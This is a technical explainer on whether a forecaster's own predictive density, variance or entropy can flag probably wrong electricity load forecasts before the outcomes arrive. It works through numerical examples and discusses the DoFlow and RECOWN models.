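# Using a forecaster's own predictive likelihood to find forecasts that are probably wrong

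## Forecast distributions, likelihood and the wait for the outcome

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible values of something not yet observed, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or next month's sales of a product. Its error is unknown until the real value arrives, but its probabilities are available from the start. Researchers have tried to use them to identify which forecasts in a large batch are probably wrong.

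Grid operators forecast load, the power drawn at a point in the network, so that they can act before a cable or transformer overloads. The Dutch distribution operator Alliander uses an open-source package to forecast congestion at thousands of grid locations, according to the *OpenSTEF* page of LF Energy, the foundation that hosts the software. Alliander must also send the transmission operator TenneT day-ahead forecasts for each point where their networks meet (LF Energy, *The Value of Open Source Short-term Energy Forecasting*, 2025). In *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025) worked with the American transmission operator MISO, which judges its day-ahead forecasts by the version made at 2 PM the day before. They describe control-room staff who correct forecasts by hand, sometimes with little time, and who would struggle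 to manage a separate forecast for every node of the grid.

A forecast's error can't be calculated until the outcome is known. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 543/2013* (2013), transmission operators in the European Union publish a day-ahead load forecast at least two hours before the day-ahead market closes, and the actual load within an hour after the period it covers.

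Suppose an operator has 5,000 forecasts at 2 PM. The errors will become known hour by hour tomorrow, the last of them about a day and a half after the forecasts were made. Tonight the staff have time to check twenty forecasts by hand, for example by calling a wind farm or investigating a meter with odd readings. If a hundred of the 5,000 are going to be badly wrong, twenty picked at random will catch 0.4 of them on average, so the operator would like a better way to choose. What counts as badly wrong also depends on the hour, because errors matter most when demand is high. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) points out that the usual averages over all hours under-represent those high-demand hours.

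### Point forecasts and forecast distributions

The *context*, x, is the past data a model forecasts from, for example two weeks of load readings at a substation. The *horizon* is the set of future time steps that the forecast covers. OpenSTEF's *Intro to Energy Forecasting* describes forecasts from 15 minutes to about seven days ahead. They become less accurate the further ahead they are, partly because weather forecasts do too.

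A *point forecast*, ŷ, is a single number for each step of the horizon. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) note in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that training on *squared error*, (y − ŷ)², pushes this number towards the mean of the possible outcomes, while training on absolute error pushes it towards the median. A point forecast leaves out the uncertainty, which a *forecast distribution*, p(y|x), keeps by assigning a probability or density to every possible outcome y, given the context x. Forecasters can reduce the distribution to a point forecast or an interval, and Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat both as summaries of it in *Beyond Point Forecasts*.

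Load varies continuously, so the probability of any exact value is zero, and p(y|x) is a *density*, or probability per unit of y. For example, a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 megawatts and a standard deviation of 5 has a density of about 0.08 per megawatt at its mean, so the load has roughly an 8% chance of landing within half a megawatt of 100. The same forecast in gigawatts has a density of about 80 per gigawatt at its mean. A density can exceed 1 because only the area under the curve has to equal 1, which makes a narrow curve tall.

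In the MISO data of Triebe and colleagues, average hourly load ranges from 0.16 megawatt-hours at the smallest node to 37 at the largest. Two forecasts with the same percentage uncertainty at those nodes would differ in log-density by about 5.4 because one node is bigger. That may be fine for an operator who cares about errors in megawatts, since larger nodes have larger errors. If the operator cares about percentage errors, the forecasts need a common scale before their densities are compared.

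### Squared error, log score and training loss

Suppose the next day comes and the load is 110 megawatts. The squared error is (110 − 100)² = 100. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the density that the model gave to the outcome that occurred:

log p(110|x) = −½ log(2π · 5²) − (110 − 100)² / (2 · 5²) ≈ −2.53 − 2.00 = −4.53

The −2.53 depends only on the spread of the forecast distribution. The −2.00 is the squared error measured against that spread. Changing the spread changes the log score a good deal, even where the error stays put:

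| Point forecast | Standard deviation | Outcome | Squared error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 110 | 100 | −4.53 |
| 100 | 2 | 110 | 100 | −14.11 |
| 100 | 10 | 110 | 100 | −3.72 |
| 100 | 20 | 120 | 400 | −4.41 |

With a standard deviation of 2, a miss of 10 is five standard deviations and very unlikely. With a standard deviation of 20, a miss of 20 is only one standard deviation, so that forecast gets a slightly better log score than the one in the top row despite having four times the squared error. Jewson (2018), in *Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts*, proved that likelihood and mean squared error rank two Gaussian forecasters identically when both have the same constant spread. Spreads vary across thousands of substations, so even perfect predictions of tomorrow's log scores would not rank the forecasts by squared error.

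Distributions are scored this way because the log score is *strictly proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true distribution. If the load's true standard deviation around the forecast is 5, stating 5 scores −3.03 on average, stating 10 scores −3.35, and stating 2.5 scores −3.84. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review the theory in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. They put a minus sign in front of the score, so that lower is better, as most recent work does. Here, higher scores are better, as in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005).

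The negative of this quantity, the *negative log-likelihood*, also serves as a training loss. During training, the outcomes are already known. The network turns each past context into the parameters of a distribution, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of −log p(y|x) over the outcomes that followed. This is maximum likelihood, an old statistical method. An influential neural version is *DeepAR* (2017), in which the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian for the next time point. *This Time is Different* (2025) combines the same kind of loss with a penalty on point errors to train Toto, a general-purpose forecaster. Toto's distributions are mixtures of Student-t curves, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

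Many current forecasters do not output a density, however. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed large pretrained forecasters and found fifteen that disclose a forecasting loss. Six train on quantiles, four on something like squared error, three on likelihood, one on cross-entropy and one on flow matching. Toto is one of the three that train on likelihood, but its successor no longer does. *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports that the Student-t mixture became numerically unstable as the model grew, and replaces it with nine *quantiles*, the values below which the load should fall with probability 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The loss for the 90% quantile is 0.9 per megawatt when the outcome is above it and 0.1 per megawatt when the outcome is below it.

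Quantiles still give a rough estimate of the density between them. In the Gaussian example, the 50% and 60% quantiles are 100 and 101.27 megawatts. Spreading 10% of the probability over that 1.27-megawatt interval gives a density of 0.079 per megawatt, close to the true value. But the outcome of 110 lies above the 90% quantile of 106.4, where the nine quantiles determine only the total probability. Computing a log score there requires assuming a shape for the tail, and large errors tend to fall in the tails.

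A forecast covering many hours raises a further difficulty, because its score depends on how the model relates the hours to each other as well as on how uncertain it is about each. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) multiplies the densities of the separate hours together, which assumes that, given the context, the error in one hour carries no information about the error in the next. Suppose the load is 10 megawatts above the forecast mean in two successive hours, each with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts. Under independence, the joint log score is −9.06. If the model instead gives the two hours a correlation of 0.9, the score is −6.33, because two errors in the same direction are then much less surprising. The distribution for each hour is the same in both cases. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove more generally that distributions for single steps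 do not determine the probability of events that depend on the whole path.

### What the operator can know tonight

Every log score above used the outcome, which nobody has at 2 PM. Without it, the operator can still evaluate the density at any load, including the forecast itself (the *density at the forecast*, here a log-density of −2.53). But the log score of this forecast will be −2.53 if the load turns out to be 100, −4.53 if it is 110 and −10.53 if it is 120. The log score works well for grading forecasts the day after and for training models on years of old data, but it can't provide the early warning.

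The operator therefore needs another number, available now, that ranks forecasts by the error found later. With twenty checks to hand out, it does not matter whether that number predicts an error of 12 megawatts or 15, as long as the worst forecasts rank near the top. Thoma, Yu and colleagues (2021) tried this in *RECOWNs*, using a likelihood on European power data. No such ranking can be perfect. Two substations may have the same context and the same forecast distribution tonight, yet one forecast may be off by 1 megawatt tomorrow and the other by 20. No number computed from that context can separate them, so one can only hope to rank forecasts by expected error.

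This task differs from anomaly detection, which looks for unusual values in data that have already arrived. Anomaly detection can find a wrongly configured meter, for example, without forecasting anything. A forecast has no outcome to inspect yet, and an unusual context is an unreliable guide to whether the forecast is wrong. The load on a public holiday may look odd and still be easy to forecast from earlier holidays. After an ordinary week, a wind farm can shut down because the market price turns negative, which OpenSTEF lists among the standard difficulties of the field.

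Expected error has two sources. *Noise*, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread of outcomes that would remain even if the forecaster knew the true distribution of y given x. *Ignorance*, or epistemic uncertainty, is the forecaster's lack of knowledge of that distribution.

Wan and colleagues split the outcome into a predictable mean μ and a remainder that no forecaster with the same information could predict. Given the context, the expected squared error of a forecast ŷ is the variance of the remainder plus (ŷ − μ)², which is the part due to the model's ignorance. Suppose the model forecasts 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the true standard deviation is also 5 but the true mean is 106. The expected squared error is 25 + 36 = 61, but the model's own distribution implies 25, and the missing 36 can't be detected from its stated spread.

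The line between noise and ignorance depends on the context. *JUCAL* (2026) observes that measuring additional features can reduce noise. Once the electricity price is part of x, for example, some of the wind farm's shutdowns are no longer noise. More data does not always reduce ignorance, although textbooks often define ignorance as the part of uncertainty that more data does reduce. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. All the training data come from one situation, where the outcomes are coin flips. In a second situation, a hidden bit that has no effect on the first decides the outcome. Any amount of data from the first situation leaves the forecaster exactly as uncertain about the second as before, while one observation from the second removes that uncertainty. A substation to which a large new customer has just connected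 is similar. Another year of readings from before the connection would help little in predicting the new customer's load, but a week of readings from after it may help a lot.

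## What a model can say about its forecast before the outcome is known

At 2 PM the operator can compute three common warning numbers from a forecast distribution. The first is the *log density* at the forecast, log p(ŷ|x). The second is the *predicted variance*, the average squared distance between the possible outcomes and their mean, weighted by the model's probabilities. The third is the *entropy*, the average of −log p(y|x) under the same weights, which equals minus the log score the model would get on average if its distribution were the true one.

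Low density, high variance and high entropy all look like reasons to check a forecast. In the simplest case they are the same reason.

### Where the three numbers agree

Suppose the distribution is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the operator issues the mean. Then:

log-density at the forecast = −½ log(2πσ²)

variance = σ²

entropy = ½ log(2πσ²) + ½

Only the standard deviation, σ, varies from one forecast to the next. As σ grows, the density at the mean falls and the variance and entropy rise, so all three measures rank 5,000 such forecasts in the same order of uncertainty. When σ is 5 megawatts, the log-density is −2.53, the variance is 25 and the entropy is 3.03. At 10 megawatts, the values are −3.22, 100 and 3.72.

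If the model's distribution is right and the operator issues its mean, the expected squared error equals the variance, σ². The variance therefore predicts the size of the squared error, while density and entropy only rank forecasts. This is why the best rule for withholding forecasts under squared error puts a limit on the variance, as Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen (2023) recount in *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation*. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) sets that limit equal to the penalty for abstaining.

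*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) derives more numbers of this kind, one from each scoring rule, by calculating a distribution's expected score if outcomes are drawn from it. Squared error gives the variance, and the log score gives the entropy. For a Gaussian, the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole cumulative distribution with the outcome, gives σ/√π, and the quadratic score gives −1/(2√π σ). All four increase with σ, so they again rank Gaussian forecasts in the same order.

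Fishkov and colleagues then tried the four uncertainty measures on ensembles, in which several networks each output a Gaussian. The average of several Gaussians need not be Gaussian, so the four measures could have differed. When the researchers discarded the most uncertain predictions and measured how well this removed the inaccurate ones, all four scored between 0.318 and 0.323 on average (lower is better), with a standard deviation of 0.007. The choice of scoring rule mattered much more when they ranked predictions only by how much the networks' predictions differed from each other. Scores then ranged from 0.325 for squared error to 0.514 for the quadratic score, with the log score at 0.397.

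Density at the mean and entropy give the same order of uncertainty whenever the distributions have the same shape, Gaussian or not, and differ only in position and width. The density at the mean is then proportional to 1/σ, and the entropy is log σ plus a constant. The order would also stay the same if an operator worried about overloads always issued the 90% quantile instead of the mean.

Inferring a large expected error from a low density therefore rests on several premises:

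- The model's distribution is close to the true one.
- Every forecast sits at the same relative position in its distribution, usually the mean.
- The distributions differ in width but not in shape.
- Each forecast is a single number.
- All the densities use the same units, and so does the error that the operator cares about.

The earlier model that forecasts 100 when the true mean is 106 breaks the first premise, and its density at the forecast does not reflect the extra error. Changes in the data often cause such errors, and an ensemble can sometimes reveal them. If one network has a mean of 100 and another a mean of 106, both with a standard deviation of 5, the combined forecast is 103 with a variance of 25 + 9 = 34, which equals the expected squared error when the true mean is 106. If both networks forecast 100, the ensemble misses the extra error just as a single model does.

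### Yes-or-no events

The inference is better justified when the forecast answers a yes-or-no question. Suppose a cable has a limit of 110 megawatts, and the operator asks whether tomorrow's load at a given hour will exceed it. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, the probability is 2.3%. The forecast answer is "no", with a likelihood of 97.7%, which people ordinarily call the model's confidence.

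If a model gives its favoured answer likelihood q and its probabilities are right, that answer is wrong with probability 1 − q, so a low likelihood means a high expected error by definition. Most of the other premises are unnecessary here, because a probability has no units and distributions over only two outcomes can't differ in shape. The variance, q(1 − q), and the entropy, −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), both fall as q rises from a half to one, so they rank the answers in the same order as confidence does.

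With three or more possible answers, ranking forecasts by entropy can give a different order from ranking them by the chance that the favoured answer is wrong. Suppose one forecast gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The second has higher entropy (0.95 compared with 0.69), but its favoured answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with 50% for either of the first forecast's top answers.

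The right way to rank forecasts by risk depends on which errors the operator wants to avoid. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, prove that when a model may abstain on some cases, ranking the cases by expected loss gives the best average result over all rates of abstention. The score used to flag doubtful forecasts should therefore be based on the same loss as the final evaluation. If the evaluation counts wrong answers, that score is one minus the largest probability in the forecast. They tested this with a random forest on CoverType, a standard classification dataset, under three different losses. The score based on the evaluation loss did best each time, by the widest margin when the loss counted wrong answers.

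A model's probabilities can help find its likely errors only if those probabilities are good. *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) plotted the entropy of an image classifier's probabilities against its actual loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The correlation was weak with the usual softmax output, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities. Replacing softmax with a layer that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which can represent uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, made the correlation strong.

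### Several hours in one forecast

A day-ahead forecast contains several values, so ranking forecasts by density can give a different order from ranking them by expected error. Suppose two forecasts each cover two hours, with independent Gaussian errors. The variances are 4 and 0.01 in the first forecast, and 1 and 1 in the second. The operator issues the mean in both cases.

| Variances of the two hours | Density at the forecast | Entropy | Expected total squared error |
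|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.23 | 4.01 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.16 | 2.84 | 2.00 |

The uneven forecast has five times the density at its mean, but its expected error is twice as large. Ranking by entropy also puts the two forecasts in the wrong order, because the entropy of a Gaussian of any dimension is a constant minus the log-density at its mean.

The reason is that the density depends on the *product* of the variances and the total squared error on their *sum*. In general, for a Gaussian over d steps with covariance matrix Σ,

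log-density at the mean = −(d/2) log(2π) − ½ log det Σ

where the determinant, det Σ, is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues (the variances along uncorrelated directions). The expected total squared error is the trace, which is the sum of the same eigenvalues. In the uneven forecast, halving the standard deviation of the quiet hour would double the density and reduce the expected squared error by 0.0075. Halving it in the volatile hour would also double the density, but would reduce the expected squared error by 3.

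The density here measures how likely the whole path is to be almost exactly right. The chance that both hours land within 0.1 megawatts of the forecast is 2.7% for the uneven forecast and 0.6% for the even one. But few operators need that precision. With a tolerance of 2 megawatts, the chance is 68% for the uneven forecast and 91% for the even one, so the even forecast is better.

This problem arises in practice with solar power. A solar park produces nothing at night, and a good model predicts this with near certainty. Suppose a model cuts its standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.001 megawatts in each of ten night hours. This raises the log-density of the day's forecast by 23, as much as cutting the standard deviation to about a fifth of its value in all fourteen daylight hours. Ranking two parks by log-density could then put them in the wrong order because of tiny differences in their night-time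 standard deviations.

Statisticians have long known the determinant as a measure of spread, which Samuel Wilks named the generalised variance in 1932, according to *Robust estimation of precision matrices under cellwise contamination* (2015). That paper calls the determinant's logarithm a very crude index for judging estimated matrices, because one eigenvalue near zero can dominate it. *What Trace Powers Reveal About Log-Determinants* (2026) explains that as the smallest eigenvalue shrinks to zero, the log-determinant falls without limit, while that eigenvalue's contribution to the trace vanishes. It proves that even when sums of the eigenvalues' squares, cubes and so on are added to the trace, no estimator that uses finitely many such sums is uniformly accurate for the geometric mean of the eigenvalues.

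The determinant is sometimes still the better choice. *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* (2019) considers both the trace and the determinant as summaries of the uncertainty in predictions of four properties of inland lakes. Changing the units of one property multiplies every lake's determinant by the same factor, so the lakes stay in the same order. The same change can reorder the lakes by trace, because the trace adds variances in different units. A load forecast doesn't have this problem, because its hours are all in megawatts and their variances can be added.

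Correlation between the hours changes the log-density at the forecast but not the expected total squared error. In the earlier two-hour example, where each hour had a standard deviation of 5 megawatts, the log-density is −5.06 if the hours are independent and −4.23 if their correlation is 0.9. The expected total squared error is 50 either way. An operator who cares about the energy over both hours together is worse off in the correlated case, despite its higher density, because errors in the same direction add up and the variance of the two-hour total is 95 instead of 50.

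Still, entropy can work in more than one dimension. Gast and Roth also trained a network to estimate optical flow, the horizontal and vertical movement of each pixel between two video frames. They report that the entropy of its two-dimensional distributions was highly correlated with the actual error. Ranking forecasts by the product of the two spreads gives a similar order to ranking them by the sum when both spreads tend to rise together. That is plausible for the two directions of a pixel's movement, but less so for a solar park's output at noon and midnight.

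### Distributions of different shapes

Even for a single hour, the numbers can conflict when the distributions differ in shape. Suppose a wind farm will either run or shut down, depending on a price that isn't among the model's inputs. With the mean subtracted, the farm's forecast distribution is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), where the second number is the variance. Another site has the single Gaussian N(0, 10). Both distributions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 10 (for the mixture, 1 within each half plus 3² for each half's distance from the mean). The last row of the table shows the effect of issuing one of the mixture's peaks as the forecast instead of its mean.

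| Distribution and forecast | Density at the forecast | Entropy | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of an error above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian, 0 | 0.126 | 2.57 | 10 | 2.52 | 5.8% |
| Mixture, 0 | 0.0044 | 2.11 | 10 | 3.00 | 0.1% |
| Mixture, 3 | 0.199 | 2.11 | 19 | 3.40 | 25% |

The three warning numbers give different results for forecasts of 0. The variance is the same at both sites. The density at the forecast is 28 times lower for the wind farm's mixture, so the wind farm would be flagged for checking. Using entropy would flag the other site instead, because the mixture has lower entropy as a result of concentrating its probability around two values.

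Which of them is right depends on how error is measured, as Hofman and colleagues' work suggests. The wind farm's forecast is almost never close, because the farm almost never produces the average of its running and idle outputs, and it has the larger expected absolute error. But its errors are nearly all around 3. An operator who only worries about errors above 6 should be more concerned about the single Gaussian, where they are about forty times as common. The low density correctly means that a near-exact forecast is unlikely, but it doesn't imply that the error will be large.

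Moving the forecast from the mean of the mixture to a peak raises its density 45-fold but nearly doubles its expected squared error. This contradicts the premise that, within a single distribution, positions with higher density have lower expected error. Anyone who picks forecasts for their high density will get peaks, and when a distribution has two separate peaks, those forecasts will have a large error about half the time.

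In *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026) defend forecasting the peak of a distribution. They argue that in skewed or two-peaked data the mean may be an unlikely or even impossible value, and the variance can overstate how uncertain the peak is. They propose to measure uncertainty by the size of the smallest region that holds a given share of the probability, averaged over all shares. On three kinds of synthetic data, this average ranked forecasts better than variance or entropy did. However, they scored each forecast by how much less probable it was than the true peak, which requires the true density, available only in simulations. An operator whose costs depend on squared error in megawatts can't conclude much from that result.

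Heavy tails can make the density at the forecast misleading even when the distribution has only one peak. A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to a variance of 1, has a density of 0.64 at its centre, compared with 0.40 for a Gaussian of the same variance. Yet it produces errors of more than four standard deviations about a hundred times as often. Staff who checked the lowest-density forecasts first would therefore check the Gaussian before the Student-t. With even heavier tails, variance cannot rank the forecasts at all. Goring and colleagues point to the Cauchy distribution, whose variance is undefined however narrow its peak.

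### Units and scale

Suppose one meter reports in megawatts and another in kilowatts. The first forecast has a standard deviation of 5 megawatts and a log-density of −2.53 at its mean. The second has a standard deviation of 2 megawatts, but the system stores this as 2,000 kilowatts, so the log-density at its mean is −8.52. Sorting by lowest density would put the second forecast ahead of the first for checking, although its expected squared error is less than a sixth as large.

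Multiplying a quantity by c divides its density by c. For every step of the horizon, the log-density falls by log c and the entropy rises by the same amount, while the variance grows by a factor of c². Changing from gigawatts to megawatts therefore lowers the log-density of a 24-hour forecast by 166. The ranking stays the same if all the forecasts change units together. For the same reason, negative entropy values don't affect the ranking, though Goring and colleagues count them against entropy. A standard deviation of 5 megawatts gives an entropy of 3.03 in megawatts and −3.88 in gigawatts.

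A 48-hour forecast isn't comparable with a 24-hour one either, because it adds up twice as many terms. Dividing by the number of hours helps with the difference in length, but not with differences in scale. The gap of 5.4 between the smallest and largest MISO nodes is per hour, and it grows to about 130 over a day.

Forecasters often put series on a common scale by dividing each one by the standard deviation of its recent values. The density then reflects uncertainty relative to each series' recent variation. Suppose the recent standard deviation is 2 megawatts at one substation and 20 at another, and the model forecasts both with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the common scale. The densities on that scale are identical, but the expected errors are about 1 and 10 megawatts. Ranking errors in megawatts requires subtracting the logarithm of each series' recent standard deviation from its log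 density, once per forecast step. An operator who cares about errors relative to each substation's usual variation can use the densities unchanged.

### DoFlow and its own trajectories

*DoFlow* (Wu, Xie and Qiu, 2025) tests a model's density for its own forecasts as an alarm on real machinery. The model is a *normalising flow*, a neural network that turns random Gaussian noise into a forecast by moving each noise value along a path, at a learned velocity, until it becomes a prediction for the next time step. Every path is reversible, so the log-density of the prediction can be calculated from the density of the noise and how much the flow stretched or squeezed the values around it. The program does this for each time step and adds up the log-densities over the whole forecast trajectory.

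The data came from Argonne National Laboratory and cover eight signals from a hydropower system, including turbine vibration and generator current. Every minute, DoFlow uses the readings so far to sample a trajectory of each signal for the next 30 minutes, then computes the trajectory's log-density. Wu and colleagues expected the log-density to be low when recent readings were abnormal. For each signal, they set a threshold at the 10th percentile of the log-densities from periods without an outage. The system raises an alarm when any signal's log-density stays below its threshold for five minutes.

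The plots show two stretches of data, each with a real outage. In both, the scores became abnormal 20 minutes before the outage in some signals and 10 minutes before in others. The separate thresholds avoid the problem of units because the method never compares the density of a vibration with that of a current.

DoFlow's score is the log-density of a trajectory drawn at random from the model, rather than of the mean forecast defined above. The average log-density over many draws is minus the entropy, so the score estimates that quantity from a single sample. For 30 independent Gaussian steps, random sampling alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 3.9. Doubling the model's standard deviation at every step would lower the score by 21 on average, which is easy to see. A 10% increase would lower it by 2.9 on average, which the noise in a single draw could easily hide. Requiring low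 scores for five minutes in a row filters out some of this noise.

Two outages are weak evidence that the alarm works, especially as Wu and colleagues used twelve in another test of the same model. They don't report how often the alarm went off without an outage. Each signal's threshold is set so that the signal falls below it in 10% of normal windows. If the eight signals were independent, at least one would be below its threshold in 57% of normal windows. The five-minute rule would remove nearly all of these cases if low scores were isolated, but few if they came in long runs. Long runs are plausible because successive forecasts share most of their context.

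The experiment was also about predicting outages, not forecast errors. Wu and colleagues measured forecast errors on the same plant, where DoFlow's root-mean-square error was 1.13 in ordinary forecasting, compared with 1.49 for the best of six other models. But they didn't check whether the low-density trajectories had the large errors.

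## A separate density model that scores the forecasts

DoFlow can compute the density of its forecasts because it is a density model. A network trained on squared error outputs only a point forecast, not a likelihood. In RECOWN (recurrent conditional Whittle network), Thoma and colleagues paired such a network with a second model that returns the log-likelihood of the point forecast given the context.

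Thoma and colleagues wanted one number for each whole forecast, so that users could quickly find the doubtful ones in a large batch. Gaussian processes provide their own uncertainty estimates, but the researchers considered them too computationally demanding for large datasets. An earlier combination of a recurrent network with a diffusion model gave uncertainty only for individual time steps.

They used two datasets. One holds European power data at 15-minute intervals, and the task is to forecast a day and a half (144 values) from the previous 14 days (1,344 values). The other holds daily sales of about 4,000 products at one location of a German retailer, and the task is to forecast three weeks from the previous half year.

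### Turning readings into waves

Both parts of RECOWN work with waves instead of individual readings. A Fourier transform rewrites T readings as a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2 and more cycles within the window. The coefficient of the wave with k cycles is

d_k = Σ x_t e^(−2πikt/T)

where the sum runs over the readings x_t. Each coefficient is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the wave and its angle gives the timing. Suppose a day's load is a smooth wave that averages 100 megawatts and peaks at 110 at noon. With 96 readings in the day, d_0 is 9,600 (the sum of the readings) and d_1 is −480. If the peak moves to 6 PM, d_1 becomes 480i, which has the same size and a different angle.

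RECOWN uses a *short-time Fourier transform*, which cuts the series into overlapping windows and transforms each separately, because a single transform of the whole fortnight would mix a cold week with a mild one. Each window covers one day of power data or 12 trading days of retail data. A bell-shaped weight, whose width is learned in training, makes readings near the edges of a window count for less. If the windows start half a day apart, the 1,344 readings of the power context become 29 windows and the forecast becomes four windows, including padding at the ends.

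For real-valued readings, half the coefficients mirror the other half, so 49 of the 96 are enough. A filter then discards the fastest waves. On the power data, it keeps about a quarter of the coefficients, or about 12 per window, which removes swings with periods shorter than about two hours.

The forecaster is a *spectral recurrent network*, a design that Moritz Wolter, Jürgen Gall and Angela Yao introduced in *Sequence Prediction using Spectral RNNs* (2020). It reads the windows in order and updates its hidden state, a list of internal numbers, after each one. With half-day spacing it takes 29 steps to read the context, instead of the 1,344 an ordinary recurrent network would need. It then outputs coefficients for the future windows. An inverse transform turns these into a load curve, the point forecast, and the scoring model receives the same coefficients as input.

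### Sums, products and marginals

The scoring model is a *sum-product network*, which builds a complicated probability density out of simple ones using only weighted sums and products. Suppose a forecast consists of just two numbers, the day's average load and the size of its daily swing, and there are two kinds of day:

| Kind of day | Weight | Average load (mean, standard deviation) | Daily swing (mean, standard deviation) |
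|---|---|---|---|
| Working day | 0.7 | 100, 5 | 20, 2 |
| Holiday | 0.3 | 80, 5 | 8, 2 |

The four Gaussians are the leaves of the network. For each kind of day, a product node multiplies the density of the average by the density of the swing. A sum node adds the two products with weights 0.7 and 0.3. For a forecast with an average of 100 and a swing of 20, the working-day branch contributes 0.7 × 0.0798 × 0.1995 and the holiday branch contributes almost nothing. The density is 0.0111, and its logarithm is −4.50.

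If the average stays at 100 but the swing changes to 8, the log-density falls to −13.34, which makes this combination about 7,000 times less likely than the first. Neither number is unusual on its own, but they belong to different kinds of day. A product node alone would miss this mismatch because it treats its inputs as independent. The sum node represents the dependence between them.

Suppose the operator wants the density of an average of 100, whatever the swing. Calculating this *marginal* density normally means integrating over every possible swing. Here the operator can get the exact result by replacing each swing leaf with 1, the total area under its curve, and repeating the calculation: 0.7 × 0.0798 + 0.3 × 0.00003 = 0.056.

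This works because the network follows two rules. All inputs to a sum node cover the same quantities, so the integral of the sum is the sum of the integrals. The inputs to a product node cover different quantities, so the integral only affects the factor that contains the swing. Without these rules, computing marginals quickly becomes infeasible. A window with 12 complex coefficients contains 24 real numbers, so integrating out three of four windows on a grid of ten values per number would take 10⁷² evaluations of the density, while a sum-product network does it in one pass.

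The full network has many layers, so it can represent far more combinations of leaves than it has nodes. For example, if each of the 48 coefficients has its own sum node over two leaves, and a product node multiplies the 48 results, the network has only 96 leaves but represents 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion. Thoma and colleagues generate the connections at random and train only the parameters.

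In RECOWN, the weights of the sum nodes and the parameters of the leaves also depend on the context. A separate neural network computes them from the context's Fourier coefficients, which makes the density conditional. If the context suggests that tomorrow is a holiday, the network might set the weights in the table to 0.1 and 0.9. The forecast of 100 and 20 would then get a log-density of −6.44 instead of −4.50.

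Other density models could also score the forecasts. Thoma and colleagues tried a masked autoregressive flow, a relative of the normalising flow in DoFlow. They point out that a sum-product network allows a wider range of exact probability calculations than a flow, and RECOWN requires marginals to score one part of a forecast at a time.

### Whittle's approximation

Peter Whittle developed a statistical justification for choosing waves over readings in the early 1950s. It applies to Gaussian series that are *stationary*, meaning that the mean is constant and the covariance between two readings depends only on how far apart they are.

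The exact likelihood of such a series requires the covariance of every pair of readings, which for 1,344 readings is a matrix with 1.8 million entries. Whittle's approximation replaces this with one term per wave. Divide each coefficient by √T. For long series, the coefficients are then nearly independent Gaussians with a mean of zero and variances

S_k = Σ Γ(h) e^(−2πikh/T)

where Γ(h) is the covariance between readings h steps apart and the sum runs over all gaps h, positive and negative. The log-likelihood becomes a simple sum, to which each wave contributes −log(πS_k) − |d_k|²/S_k. *Bayesian Learning of Relational Graph in Semiparametric High-dimensional Time Series* (2024) describes the transform as an approximate decorrelator. It also treats a Gaussian likelihood as a working likelihood for series that aren't Gaussian.

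Yu, Ventola and Kersting combined the approximation with sum-product networks in *Whittle Networks* (2021), the direct predecessor of RECOWN. Their network models the joint distribution of several whole series, because calculations with earlier graphical models of time series can take exponential time. RECOWN models only the distribution of the forecast given the context.

Whittle's likelihood comes from assuming that a result for infinitely long series also holds at finite length, as *Spectral domain likelihoods for Bayesian inference in time-varying parameter models* (2024) sets out. The assumption matters more for short windows. Take a series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random shock with a variance of 1. The true variances of its coefficients, for plain windows of the two lengths that RECOWN uses, are:

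| Wave | Whittle's variance | True variance, 96 readings | True variance, 12 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest (k = 0) | 100 | 90 | 43 |
| Fastest (k = T/2) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The approximation is off by about 10% with 96 readings, and with 12 it more than doubles the variance of the slowest wave. *Linear Time GPs for Inferring Latent Trajectories from Neural Spike Trains* (2023) uses Whittle's likelihood to fit Gaussian processes faster. It notes that this likelihood is a biased estimate and that later versions reduce the bias.

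Electricity load isn't stationary. In a stationary series, peaks are equally likely at any time of day, so the once-a-day coefficient averages zero. Load peaks at about the same hours every day, so its coefficient doesn't average zero, and in the example with the noon peak it was −480. Coefficients from overlapping windows also aren't independent, because neighbouring windows share readings.

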